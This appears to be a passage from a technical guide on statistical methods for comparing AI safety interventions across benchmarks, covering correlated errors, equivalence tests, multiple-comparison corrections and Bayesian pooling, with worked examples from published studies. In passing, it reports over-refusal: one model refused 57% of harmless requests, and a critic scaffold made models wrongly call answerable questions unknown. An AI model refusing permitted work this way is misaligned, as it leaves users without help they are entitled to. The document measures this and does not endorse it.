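Errors can also be negatively correlated. If a training run produces an unusually cautious model, that model will score better on harmful requests and worse on benchmarks that penalize refusing harmless ones. With five benchmarks of each kind, a large difference in caution in either direction will leave each method ahead on about five, which a reader could easily mistake for evidence that the methods are alike.

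### The effective number of benchmarks

Let v be the variance of B's lead on one benchmark, and suppose the errors on every pair of benchmarks have correlation r. The average lead over k benchmarks then has variance

v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.

With independent errors it would be v/k. The effective number of benchmarks is the number of independent ones that would give the same precision:

k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

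Ten benchmarks with r = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent benchmarks. A hundred would count as 1.98, and the total can never exceed 1/r, which is 2. If the correlations differ between pairs, their average can replace r, provided the variances are similar.

The developer can calculate the correlation r from the earlier figures. With one run per method and a standard deviation of 1 pp between runs, random variation in training adds 2 pp² to the variance of B's lead on every benchmark, assuming it shifts all ten equally. The choice of items adds another 2.4 pp² on each 500-item benchmark. So r is 2/4.4, or 0.45, and the ten benchmarks count as about two independent ones. With five runs per method, r falls to 0.14 and they count as 4.4. For a claim about the two finished models, r is zero and they count as ten.

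Ignoring this correlation can produce a false claim of equivalence. Each benchmark's lead, as an estimate of the difference between the methods, has a standard error of 2.1 pp. Dividing by √10, as if the ten benchmarks were independent, gives a standard error of 0.66 pp for the average. The 90% interval around the observed lead of 0.4 pp is then −0.7 to +1.5 pp, which lies within a 2 pp margin and passes the equivalence test. The correct interval is −2.1 to +2.9 pp, which extends beyond the margin and fails the test.

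The developer can't estimate r from a single run per method. Several runs make an estimate unnecessary, because the developer can average the ten scores within each run, and the spread of those averages already reflects any correlation caused by random variation in training.

### What correlation does to a tally

For ten independent benchmarks, the sign test requires at least nine wins on one side for significance, which happens by chance in 2% of studies. When the benchmarks are correlated at r = 0.5, the true rate is simple to derive.

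We can write the error on benchmark i as S + Uᵢ, where S is common to all ten benchmarks and Uᵢ is specific to benchmark i. If S and the Uᵢ are independent and normal with the same variance, the errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5. When the methods are equally good, B wins benchmark i if S + Uᵢ > 0, that is, if S > −Uᵢ. B's number of wins is therefore the number of the ten values −Uᵢ that lie below S.

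Because the normal distribution is symmetric, S and the ten values −Uᵢ are eleven independent draws from one distribution. S is equally likely to have any rank among the eleven, so every tally from 0 to 10 has a probability of 1/11. Four of the eleven tallies (0, 1, 9 and 10) meet the "9 of 10" rule, so the test wrongly finds a difference in 36% of studies.

| Error correlation | Effective number of ten benchmarks | False positives under the "9 of 10" rule |
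|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 7% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 14% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 36% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 63% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 raises the error rate above 5%. At the developer's 0.45, the rate is about a third. Requiring one side to win all ten benchmarks doesn't help much, since at r = 0.5 this happens in 2/11 of studies, or 18%. At that correlation, one side would have to win 40 benchmarks out of 40 for the result to be significant.

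### Three ways to combine tests

A developer comparing finished models on separate items can combine the item-level results instead of counting wins. Kübler and colleagues offer three tests of whether a compressed model is worse than the original on any of several benchmarks. On each benchmark, b is the number of items that only the original passes, and c is the number that only the compressed model passes.

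The pooled test adds up b and c across benchmarks and applies a one-sided McNemar test to the totals. It is best at finding a small loss spread over many benchmarks.

The largest-drop test calculates z = (b − c)/√(b + c) for each benchmark and keeps the highest value. It then simulates the disagreements on every benchmark as fair coin tosses, thousands of times, to estimate how high that value gets by chance. The test is best at finding a loss confined to one benchmark.

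Fisher's method adds the logarithms of the benchmarks' p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. If no benchmark shows a loss, the result follows a chi-squared distribution with twice as many degrees of freedom as there are benchmarks. One very small p-value or several moderately small ones can make the result large.

In simulations with up to 20 benchmarks, Kübler and colleagues gave the compressed model a loss of either 0.4 percentage points on every benchmark or 1.6 percentage points on one. The pooled test was most powerful when the loss was spread across all benchmarks, and the largest-drop test was most powerful when it was limited to one. Fisher's method ranked between them in both cases.

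The tests gave conflicting results for a version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 8-bit weights. The single-benchmark p-values below are calculated from the published counts.

| Benchmark | Items | Only original passes | Only compressed version passes | One-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | 79 | 83 | 0.65 |
| GPQA | 1,192 | 17 | 4 | 0.004 |
| IFEval | 541 | 30 | 26 | 0.34 |
| MATH | 5,000 | 303 | 270 | 0.09 |
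| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 138 | 163 | 0.93 |
| MuSR | 756 | 10 | 3 | 0.05 |
| All six | 25,282 | 577 | 549 | 0.21 |

The pooled test was not significant (p = 0.21), partly because small gains on MMLU-Pro and BBH offset about half of the losses elsewhere. The largest-drop test gave p = 0.014 and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013, mainly because of the 17–4 split on GPQA. These results are compatible because a model can get worse on one benchmark while its total score barely changes. But the study tested thirteen compressed versions, so one result like this could be due to chance. Even if the loss on GPQA is real, it is about 1.1 pp, which is within a 2 pp margin.

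Kübler and colleagues flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This could in principle raise the false positive rate to 15%, though it was usually lower in their simulations. Splitting a benchmark into subjects or merging two benchmarks changes the results of the largest-drop test and Fisher's method, but not the pooled result. Researchers who use the largest-drop test or Fisher's method should therefore decide in advance how to divide the benchmarks.

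All three tests assume independent errors. This assumption is reasonable for fixed models on separate items but fails for a claim about training methods when each method has only one run. If ten benchmarks were exact copies of one another, each with p = 0.20, Fisher's method would combine them into a p-value of about 0.04, even though they provide no more evidence than one benchmark.

These are tests for a loss, so a claim of equivalence still needs a confidence interval for the average and a limit on the loss on each benchmark.

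### Weighting by items or by benchmark

An average across benchmarks depends on how they are weighted. Pooling the items gives a benchmark with 10,000 items twenty times the weight of one with 500, while averaging the benchmark scores gives every benchmark equal weight. The two averages agree for the developer's benchmarks, which all have 500 items, but when benchmarks differ in size, the two methods can disagree about which intervention scores higher.

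Kübler and colleagues also tested a version of the basic Llama 3.1 8B model from which developers had pruned some of the weights.

| Benchmark | Items | Change in score after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | 5,761 | +0.1 pp |
| GPQA | 1,192 | −1.1 pp |
| IFEval | 541 | +5.4 pp |
| MATH | 5,000 | −6.3 pp |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | −3.5 pp |
| MuSR | 756 | +8.1 pp |
| Average, weighted by items | | −2.6 pp |
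| Average, each benchmark equal | | +0.4 pp |

The pooled test gives overwhelming evidence of a loss (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁹), yet the average benchmark score rose slightly. A paper that reported only the average score could suggest that pruning made no difference, even though scores changed by more than 3 percentage points on every benchmark except BBH and GPQA.

Item weighting gives a more precise estimate if the true difference is the same on every benchmark. If the difference varies, item weighting gives the most influence to the behaviours with the longest benchmarks, though length often has little to do with importance. Equal weighting avoids this but depends on how the material is divided into benchmarks, because splitting one in two doubles its influence relative to the others.

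For a deployment decision, the best weights usually come from expected use and harm. If B's lead on benchmark i is dᵢ and the benchmark's weight is wᵢ, with weights that sum to 1, the average lead is Σwᵢdᵢ. When the errors in the dᵢ are independent, the variance of this average is Σwᵢ²vᵢ, where vᵢ is the variance of dᵢ. The developer has to choose the weights before seeing the results, for the same reason that it has to choose the margin beforehand.

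### A study in which the average passed

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, provides the most detailed example of how much an average can hide. A scaffold is software that controls how a model receives a task and what happens to its answers. The study tested whether scaffolds change measured safety, using six models: Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Claude Opus 4.6, Mistral Large 2, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds:

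- **ReAct:** the model reasons in steps and can use simple tools, such as a calculator.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the answer, and the first copy may revise it once.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the task into parts, answers them separately and combines the results.

The 2,617 items came from four benchmarks. BBQ measures social bias, TruthfulQA measures whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and a third benchmark measures sycophancy. The fourth combines XSTest and OR-Bench to test whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. After exclusions, 60,112 scored answers remained. Gringras had preregistered a margin of 2 percentage points, which he considered the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a deployment decision.

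The table shows the change in safety compared with direct answers. The last row is calculated from the four above it.

| Benchmark | ReAct | Multi-agent | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | −0.2 pp (equivalent) | −7.6 pp | −8.3 pp |
| TruthfulQA | +0.6 pp (equivalent) | +4.1 pp | −19.3 pp |
| XSTest/OR-Bench | −5.2 pp | −0.5 pp (equivalent) | +6.7 pp |
| Sycophancy | +0.3 pp (equivalent) | +2.1 pp | +0.2 pp |
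| All, weighted by items | −0.8 pp (equivalent) | −0.8 pp (equivalent) | −7.3 pp |
| All, each benchmark equal | −1.1 pp | −0.5 pp | −5.2 pp |

The pooled multi-agent effect had a 90% interval of −1.4 to −0.3 pp, well inside the equivalence margin. The effect was also statistically significant, so the verdict was "different and equivalent". But only four of the 12 separate comparisons passed the equivalence test, and only one of those four was for the multi-agent scaffold.

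Its pooled result depends on the mix of items. BBQ supplied about 32% of the answers. If it had supplied 44%, with the same results on each benchmark, the pooled loss would have been about 2 pp. Without BBQ, the pooled result would have been a gain of about 2.3 pp. Weighting the benchmarks equally would not have revealed the problem, because that average also passes.

The loss on BBQ came from questions where the passage gives enough information to answer. Accuracy on these fell from 84.9% to 67.9%, while on questions with no answer in the passage it rose from 96.8% to 98.6%. The critic probably made the models too ready to say that the answer was unknown. In a follow-up experiment, stronger instructions to look for bias raised the rate of such replies on answerable questions from 9.4% to 31.6%. A developer might well mind this less than an increase in prejudiced answers, but the change is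 large, and the pooled figure doesn't show it.

Averaging over models hid differences too. The multi-agent scaffold raised Llama 4's overall score by 3.8 pp and lowered those of GPT-5.2 and Mistral Large 2 by 3.9 pp each. On sycophancy, map-reduce worsened Opus 4.6's results by 16.8 pp and improved Llama 4's by 18.8 pp. The pooled 90% interval for map-reduce versus direct answers on sycophancy ran from −1.5 to +2.1 pp, missing equivalence by less than 0.1 pp. With a slightly larger benchmark, map-reduce could have passed the equivalence test.

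*I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, an earlier post about the study, calls the multi-agent scaffold's "aggregate equivalence" misleading. The equivalence verdict is correct for the average over these models and items, but it would be poor advice for anyone deploying one model for one purpose.

The map-reduce results also show that one fault can affect several benchmarks at once. BBQ, TruthfulQA and the sycophancy benchmark are multiple choice, and splitting the questions removed the answer options from nearly all the parts. When Gringras restored the options on 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA items, four of five models recovered 40% to 91% of their loss, and Llama 4 recovered none. The large losses on BBQ and TruthfulQA are therefore partly the same fault counted twice, and testing more items would not have removed it.

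These results also call for caution because Gringras built the evaluation mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models tested. Excluding Opus 4.6 reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 pp, and the small losses under the other two scaffolds are no longer significant. He recommends that an independent team repeat the study with software built using a different model.

### Resampling that keeps the correlation

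A bootstrap can account for correlation without a formula if it resamples linked results together. Gringras resampled whole items, keeping each item's answers from every model under every scaffold. The table compares the resulting 90% intervals with intervals that treat every answer as independent.

| Scaffold | Treating answers as independent | Drawing whole items |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | −1.6 to +0.1 pp | −1.2 to −0.3 pp |
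| Multi-agent | −1.7 to 0.0 pp | −1.4 to −0.3 pp |

Here, allowing for correlation made the intervals narrower. Direct and scaffolded answers to the same item tend to agree, and as in any paired comparison, the variation they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Positive correlation between the leads on different benchmarks widens the intervals, because those leads are added together. A bootstrap accounts for both kinds of correlation if it keeps correlated results together when resampling.

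What the developer should draw depends on the claim:

- For the two finished models, draw items within each benchmark and keep both models' results together. If an item appears in two benchmarks, it should enter or leave both at once.
- For the two methods, also draw training runs, and let each run bring its scores on all ten benchmarks. Drawing runs separately for each benchmark would destroy the correlation from training luck.
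- For safety benchmarks in general, draw benchmarks as well. With only a few, an ordinary t interval on the benchmark averages is more reliable.

The last step can change the conclusion. The four multi-agent effects average −0.5 pp, with a standard deviation of 5.1 pp. If these benchmarks were a random sample of safety benchmarks, the 90% interval for the average effect across such benchmarks would be roughly −6.5 to +5.5 pp. The scaffold's equivalence within 2 pp therefore applies to these four benchmarks, and the data provide very little evidence about its effect on another benchmark.

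### How reliable a single safety score is

Some developers want to combine several benchmarks into one safety score to rank models. Gringras used a generalizability coefficient to estimate how reliable such a score would be. The coefficient is the share of the variation in models' average scores that reflects consistent differences between the models. The rest comes from the particular benchmarks and scaffolds in the study. A coefficient of 1 would mean that another set of benchmarks and scaffolds would rank the models the same way, and 0 would mean that the ranking depended entirely on which ones the study used.

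The estimate was 0.251, so only about a quarter of the variation was consistent. The models' underlying averages had a standard deviation of about 2.6 percentage points, compared with about 4.5 for the part that depended on the selection. For example, GPT-5.2 was second best at resisting sycophancy among the five models with valid sycophancy scores, but it refused 57% of harmless requests, compared with an average of 31% for all six models.

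The 95% interval for the coefficient ran from 0 to 0.879, a range that includes both useless and very good values. It was this wide mainly because the calculation used only five models. Dropping the sycophancy benchmark raised the estimate to 0.58, and a method that could include all six models gave 0.37. The projected coefficient with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds was 0.51.

The earlier post reported a coefficient of 0.000, with an interval from 0 to 0.752, and called separate reporting "a mathematical necessity". Gringras later found that an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had produced the sycophancy answers attributed to Gemini 3 Pro, and excluded those answers. The revised paper makes the weaker claim that the data do not support using a single score for deployment decisions. This seems right, because an estimate that changes this much when one model is excluded can't establish that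 the true reliability is low.

The coefficient depends on how benchmark scores correlate across models, so it doesn't affect the test of A against B. The developer can estimate B's average lead on ten chosen benchmarks very precisely even if those benchmarks are useless for ranking models in general. A low coefficient can also mean the models are about equally safe overall.

Gringras also reports that the choice of benchmark explained 15.1% of the variation in results and the scaffold only 0.5%. Most of that gap exists because the benchmarks differ in difficulty. With direct answers, the models passed 90.8% of BBQ items but only 33.8% of sycophancy items, and such differences cancel when two interventions are tested on the same items. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark is more useful. It explained 1.5% of the variation, about three times the scaffold's own share, so which benchmarks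 a scaffold helped or hurt mattered more than its average effect.

### How far safety benchmarks measure the same thing

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined track general capability, meaning a model's overall performance on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. Scores for truthfulness, alignment and resistance to fixed attacks rose strongly with capability. Scores for bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy) and resistance to adaptive attacks were only weakly related to it. More capable models tended to do worse on sycophancy and the risk of helping to make weapons.

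Gringras's 2026 data allow a rough comparison with newer models. The six models' rankings on BBQ and TruthfulQA, using 300 items from each, had a correlation of 0.77. Among the five models with sycophancy scores, those that resisted sycophancy better also tended to do better on TruthfulQA (rank correlation 0.9). If truthfulness still tracks capability, sycophancy may no longer get worse as models improve. But five or six models are far too few to establish this, and the two studies may have measured sycophancy differently.

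High correlations between benchmark scores would limit what the developer can conclude from the tests, though the tests would still be valid. If ten benchmarks mostly measure capability, two models made by applying different interventions to the same base model will tend to score alike on all ten, because they start with the same capability. The developer could then establish equivalence on every benchmark without learning much about safety. Scoring the unprotected model on each benchmark, as suggested earlier, would reveal this problem.

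## Handling many comparisons

Comparing A with B on ten benchmarks takes ten tests. If the developer adds two more interventions, C and D, there are six pairs and 60 tests for a difference. Comparing each pair's average score as well brings the total to 66, and running an equivalence test alongside each doubles the total to 132. At the 5% level, the 60 tests would give three significant differences on average even if all four interventions were identical.

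Published studies can easily include this many tests. *Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) tested a prompt that makes a model check a programming task for offensive language before writing code. It compared the prompt with four alternatives on six models, two benchmarks and six measures, which makes 288 tests. One measure is another divided by four, so 48 of the tests are duplicates.

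### Two error rates and three corrections

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests. For ten independent tests at the 5% level, with no true differences, it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The false discovery rate is the average share of positive results that are false. A developer who would change a release decision because of a single significant result should limit the family-wise error rate. Someone screening many prompts for a follow-up study can usually tolerate a few false positives and limit the false discovery rate instead.

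Three corrections are common. For k tests at an overall level of 5%, they work like this:

- Bonferroni's correction compares every p-value with 0.05/k.
- Holm's procedure sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/k, the next with 0.05/(k − 1), and so on. It stops at the first one that misses its threshold.
- The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure compares the i-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × i/k. It finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold, then counts that one and all smaller ones as significant.

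Suppose the developer compares C with A on the ten benchmarks, and C leads on all of them. The p-values below are invented, and each lead is the one that would produce its p-value with 500 items and 12% discordance. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005 in every row.

| C's lead | p | Holm's threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Significant under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 pp | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | All three |
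| 4.5 pp | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | All three |
| 4.3 pp | 0.006 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | Holm, Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3.6 pp | 0.021 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3.5 pp | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | Benjamini–Hochberg |
| 3.3 pp | 0.034 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | None |
| 3.1 pp | 0.048 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | None |
| 1.9 pp | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | None |
| 1.2 pp | 0.45 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | None |
| 0.4 pp | 0.80 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | None |

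Without a correction, seven differences are significant. Two remain significant under Bonferroni, three under Holm and five under Benjamini–Hochberg. The fourth-smallest p-value, 0.021, is slightly above its own Benjamini–Hochberg threshold, but it is still significant because the fifth-smallest meets its threshold.

Bonferroni and Holm both keep the family-wise error rate at or below 5%, no matter how the tests are correlated. Holm always finds at least as many differences as Bonferroni, so the main reason to use Bonferroni is that a reader can check it at a glance. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively correlated in certain ways, but not under every kind of correlation.

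Holm's advantage over Bonferroni grows when many differences are real. Tan and colleagues used Holm's procedure and found 258 of their 288 comparisons significant. Bonferroni's threshold for 288 tests would be 0.00017. If they applied Holm's procedure to all 288 as one family, its threshold had risen to 0.05/30, or 0.0017, after those 258 rejections. Neither correction fixes p-values that are too small to begin with. Some of these may be, because the item-level tests appear to treat the smaller benchmark's 820 samples as independent, when they are 164 programming tasks, each repeated with five offensive words.

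### Why a stricter correction makes false likeness more common

A correction protects against claiming differences that do not exist by making every difference harder to detect, so more results are non-significant. In the table, a researcher who read "not significant" as "alike" would call A and C alike on three benchmarks without a correction, five with Benjamini–Hochberg, seven with Holm and eight with Bonferroni, all from the same data. None of the ten benchmarks would pass an equivalence test at a 2 pp margin.

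The problem gets worse as a study makes more comparisons. Suppose C is truly 3 pp better than A on each of ten benchmarks. With 500 items per benchmark, uncorrected tests would miss the difference on about five of them. A Bonferroni correction for ten tests would raise that to about eight, and a correction for all 60 tests in the four-intervention study would raise it to about nine. So as researchers added interventions and corrected properly for the extra tests, A and C would seem more alike.

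Claims that a safety fix does not reduce performance are especially vulnerable to this problem. In Tan and colleagues' study, the 30 non-significant comparisons either tested differences in how often the programs worked or compared the safety prompt with a version that lacked a worked example. A reader could easily conclude that the programs worked as often with the safety prompt as without it. But for GPT-5.4-mini on the larger benchmark, the share of working programs fell from 95.7% to 94.9%. Tan and colleagues' paired intervals are much better evidence about whether performance changed than the corrected p-values.

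Correcting equivalence tests for multiple comparisons is cautious because it makes equivalence harder to claim. *NOLLI*, the English and Korean puzzle benchmark, applied Holm's correction to its equivalence tests but left its difference tests uncorrected, which made differences easy to flag and equivalence hard to establish. A study that hopes to show equivalence should lean this way. Correcting only the difference tests would instead make differences harder to flag without making equivalence harder to claim.

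### A claim of equivalence on every benchmark

A developer who claims that A and B are equivalent on all ten benchmarks does not need to correct for multiple comparisons. The developer tests each benchmark for equivalence at the ordinary 5% level, and the claim is supported only if all ten tests pass.

The reason is the intersection-union principle. The null hypothesis is that the true difference reaches the margin on at least one benchmark. Suppose it does so on the self-harm benchmark. The developer can then wrongly claim equivalence overall only if the self-harm test passes, which happens at most 5% of the time. The other nine tests must also pass, which can only lower that probability. Boulaguiem, Insolia and colleagues (2024), in *Multivariate Adjustments for Average Equivalence Testing*, credit the proof to Berger (1982). *On the Confidence Intervals in Bioequivalence Studies* (2023)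 presents the principle as part of the theoretical basis of TOST, which also requires two tests to pass and runs each at 5%.

Drug regulators use the same reasoning. Many require a generic drug to match the brand-name product in both the total amount that reaches the blood and the peak concentration, with a separate test for each.

Requiring all ten tests to pass reduces power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, all ten will pass only 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or 11%. With a 5 pp margin, the developer's 500-item benchmarks each have 89% power if the models are equal, and all ten would pass about 30% of the time. For an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs 97.8% power. At a 2 pp margin and 12% discordance, that takes about 4,650 items per benchmark, compared with 2,570 for a single test at 80% power. Positively correlated errors would make the tests pass or fail together,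 which would reduce the loss of power somewhat.

The procedure is also stricter than it needs to be. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021), a guide to planning experiments with several outcomes, notes that the procedure's true error rate is generally below 5%. Suppose B differs from A by exactly 5 pp on one benchmark and not at all on the other nine. The developer would wrongly claim equivalence on all ten about 1.7% of the time (0.05 × 0.34).

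Boulaguiem and colleagues recover some of this lost power. Their method raises the significance level of the individual tests until the error rate of the overall claim reaches 5%, allowing for correlation between outcomes. For the developer's ten benchmarks, with a 5 pp margin and independent errors, each test can use a level of about 8.8%, which raises the chance of passing all ten from 30% to 53%. The 5% guarantee covers only the joint claim, so the developer could not quote one of the ten as an equivalence result in its own right. Sceptical readers will also need some explanation of why the individual tests use a level of nearly 9%.

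Boulaguiem and colleagues reject using a single measure of overall distance between the two sets of scores because, as with an average, one large difference can be hidden among many small ones.

### A claim of equivalence on some benchmarks

The principle does not cover a claim like "equivalent on seven of ten benchmarks". If B differed from A by exactly the margin on all ten, each test would have a 5% chance of passing, and at least one would pass in 40% of studies. The developer therefore has to correct for all ten tests, including those that failed, before naming the benchmarks where the interventions perform alike.

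Holm's procedure also works here when applied to the larger of the two TOST p-values from each benchmark. Under Bonferroni's correction with ten equivalence tests, each one-sided test runs at 0.5%, so the 99% interval has to fit inside the margin instead of the 90% interval. At a 2 pp margin, a single benchmark then needs about 4,470 items for 80% power.

*Similarity of multiple dose-response curves in interlaboratory studies in regulatory toxicology* (2020) draws this distinction for laboratories that run the same test on a chemical. An analyst who wants to show that all the laboratories agree can test each comparison at the uncorrected 5% level, but one who wants to say which of them agree needs a correction. In the paper's example, six laboratories gave similar results and the seventh was borderline, so the data supported a claim about which laboratories agree but not the claim that all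 of them do. A safety developer will often be in the same position, and reporting that two interventions are equivalent on six of ten benchmarks, with the other four undecided, can be more useful than a failed claim about all ten.

### Several interventions at once

Intervention A can be equivalent to B, and B to C, without A being equivalent to C. Suppose the margin is 2 pp and the true pass rates of A, B and C are 60%, 61.5% and 63%. A and B differ by 1.5 pp, as do B and C, but A and C differ by 3 pp. Knowing that both neighbouring pairs are within 2 pp guarantees only that A and C are within 4 pp. Showing that a whole group of interventions performs alike therefore requires testing every pair, including the best against the worst.

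In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) compared ten language models, testing every pair. Forty-seven volunteers rated the models' answers to 62 questions, ten of them about safety and ethics. Each volunteer compared the answers with an expert's reference answer on a five-point scale, without knowing which model had written them. The researchers converted the ratings to a deviation score, from 0% for completely faithful to 100% for completely unfaithful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 47% and 49%, and the other eight scored between 77.6% and 80.5%.

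Eight models make 28 pairs. All 28 passed the equivalence test at the main margin of 5 pp, and 24 passed at a stricter margin of 3 pp. The plan also included a lenient margin of 7 pp, but testing at that margin adds no information because every pair that passes at 5 pp also passes at 7 pp.

The four pairs that failed the equivalence test at 3 pp show that equivalence does not always carry along a chain of models. Llama 4 Maverick, at 77.6%, failed against ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen. The paper does not name the fourth pair, but its question-by-question scores suggest it was Llama and Copilot, with a 90% interval that reaches 3.1 pp. So Llama passed against Grok, and Grok passed against Qwen, but Llama failed against Qwen. The eight models therefore do not form a single equivalent group at this margin.

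The researchers describe no correction for the 28 equivalence tests. The claim that all 28 pairs are within 5 pp doesn't need one, because it required every test to pass. A correction is needed for the claim that 24 pairs are within 3 pp, and it would probably lower that count, because Mistral's score was about 2.2 pp from DeepSeek's and Qwen's, close to the 3 pp limit.

The study's methods section names a test for independent samples, although all the models answered the same questions. Under that test, the interval for the gap between Llama and Qwen would reach about 5.1 pp, so the pair would not have counted as equivalent. A paired analysis of the published scores gives a gap of 2.9 pp with a 90% interval of 2.1 to 3.7 pp, so the reported result fits only a paired test.

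The same interval contradicts the description of the eight models as "statistically indistinguishable", which rests on an overall test that ignored the pairing (p = 0.27). Llama's deviation is lower than Qwen's too consistently to be chance, with a paired p-value below 0.000001, far below the threshold after correcting for 28 tests. Llama also ranked best of the eight in 91% of resamples of the questions. The difference between Llama and Qwen is therefore real, but small enough for the two to be equivalent at a 5 pp margin.

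The case for a 5 pp margin is less clear. The margin corresponds to 0.2 points on the rating scale, and Aledhari and colleagues justify it mainly by comparing it with the gap of 30 pp or more between these eight models and the two best. It is small next to that gap, but a developer choosing among the eight might still care about differences smaller than 5 pp.

Testing fewer pairs is often better. If A is the safeguard in use, the developer can compare B, C and D with A and skip comparing them with each other. This cuts the number of tests from 60 to 30 and still tests which of them could replace A, but it does not justify saying that B, C and D are equivalent to each other.

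### Choosing the best of many

To correct for multiple comparisons, researchers need to know how many tests they ran. They can easily lose track when they try many variants of a prompt or training method and write up the best one, and automated searches now make it easy to try large numbers of variants.

The winner's score is too high on average, because the selection favours lucky results. If N methods are equally good and their chance errors are independent and normal, the best of them will score above its true value by about

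Φ⁻¹((N − 0.375)/(N + 0.25))

standard errors, where Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into the matching point on the standard normal curve. This gives 1.5 standard errors for ten methods and 2.6 for 150.

Suppose the developer tests 150 variants of B on the same 500 items, and any two of them disagree on 12%. An easy or hard sample of items shifts all the variants' scores together, so it does not help one beat another. The remaining error, which is specific to each variant, has a standard error of 1.1 pp. Even if all 150 variants are equally good, the best scorer will therefore land about 2.9 pp above the average of the others. If A is equally good too, an ordinary test will find the winner significantly better than A in a little under half of such searches.

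Selection can also produce a false claim of non-inferiority. Suppose all 150 variants are cheaper than A and each is truly 2 pp worse, exactly at the margin. A single variant chosen in advance would pass the non-inferiority test 5% of the time, but the best of the 150 would pass about 60% of the time, and whenever it passed, the developer would replace A with a worse variant.

The most reliable remedy is fresh data. The developer can search as widely as they like on one set of items, pick a winner, and compare it with A on new items. This comparison needs no correction because it involves only one test. If the search involved training, supporting a claim about the method also requires new training runs.

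When there isn't enough data for a second set, the developer can name one primary comparison before starting, such as B against A on the average of the ten benchmarks with a 2 pp margin. That test can then use the full 5% level, and the remaining results count as exploratory. Recording the plan publicly with a date (preregistration) lets outsiders check that the primary comparison was not chosen afterwards. If the plan lists all 60 tests as equally important, preregistration does not correct for the number of tests, but it does let readers see how many there were.

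### One model for all the benchmarks

Some statisticians would drop the corrections and analyse all the results in a single Bayesian model. In *Time for a Change*, Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016) urged machine learning researchers to abandon significance tests. Demšar, a co-author, had recommended the Wilcoxon test for such comparisons in an earlier paper.

They compared two simple classifiers on 54 datasets and found a significant difference on 19. Two of the other 35 datasets had almost the same p-value (0.62 and 0.60), but the differences between the classifiers clustered near zero on one and were much more spread out on the other. The p-values therefore could not show which dataset gave better evidence that the classifiers perform alike. They think researchers want to know how probable it is that one method is better than the other, or better by more than 1 percentage point.

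A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that two methods perform alike. It starts from a prior, a distribution describing which true differences were plausible before the data, and updates it to give a posterior distribution. The analyst also chooses a region of practical equivalence, which serves the same purpose as the equivalence margin. The posterior probabilities below, inside and above this region are the probabilities that one method is worse than, similar to or better than the other. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016) uses a region of ±1 percentage point but notes that no limits are uniquely correct, so choosing a margin is still difficult.

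For one benchmark, switching to a Bayesian analysis can make little difference. On the inconclusive benchmark, B leads by 2.0 pp with a standard error of 1.55 pp. With a prior that treats all differences as equally plausible and a region of ±2 pp, there is a 50% probability that B is better by more than 2 pp, a 49.5% probability that the two are alike, and a 0.5% probability that B is worse by more than 2 pp. The 50% and 0.5% are also the p-values from the two one-sided tests, so requiring a 95% probability that the two are alike is almost the same rule as TOST. Benavoli and colleagues' complaint that significance tests cannot support equivalence is fair against tests for a difference, but much weaker against equivalence tests.

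The larger change comes from modelling several benchmarks together. In a hierarchical model, B's true lead on each benchmark comes from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation τ, and the observed lead adds chance error with standard error s. Given τ, the estimate for benchmark i is

w × (observed lead on i) + (1 − w) × (estimate of μ), where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

This is called partial pooling. If the benchmarks truly vary a lot, w is near 1 and each estimate depends mostly on that benchmark's own data. If they hardly vary, w is near 0 and all the estimates move towards the average.

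The developer's ten leads range from −1.8 to +2.2 pp and average +0.4. The table shows how the conclusions depend on τ, assuming a flat prior on μ.

| True spread between benchmarks (τ) | Estimated lead where B scored +2.2 pp | Probability alike on that benchmark | Probability alike on a new benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.4 pp | over 99% | over 99% |
| 1 pp | +0.9 pp | 87% | 90% |
| 2 pp | +1.5 pp | 64% | 64% |
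| No pooling | +2.2 pp | 45% | – |

With τ at 1 pp, there is an 8% chance that B is better by more than 2 pp on a new benchmark and a 2% chance that it is worse by more than 2 pp. These probabilities assume that the new benchmark resembles the ten already tested, which is a strong assumption.

Partial pooling also partly corrects for selection. If 150 variants are equally good, their scores will vary about as much as chance predicts, so the model will estimate almost no true spread between them and shrink the winner's 2.9 pp lead nearly to zero. *Comparison of 14 different families of classification algorithms on 115 binary datasets* (2016) fits many methods in one such model and uses it to estimate every pairwise difference. Supporters prefer this to handling multiple comparisons with a stricter threshold, because it adjusts the estimates themselves and does not inflate the number of "non-significant"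 pairs.

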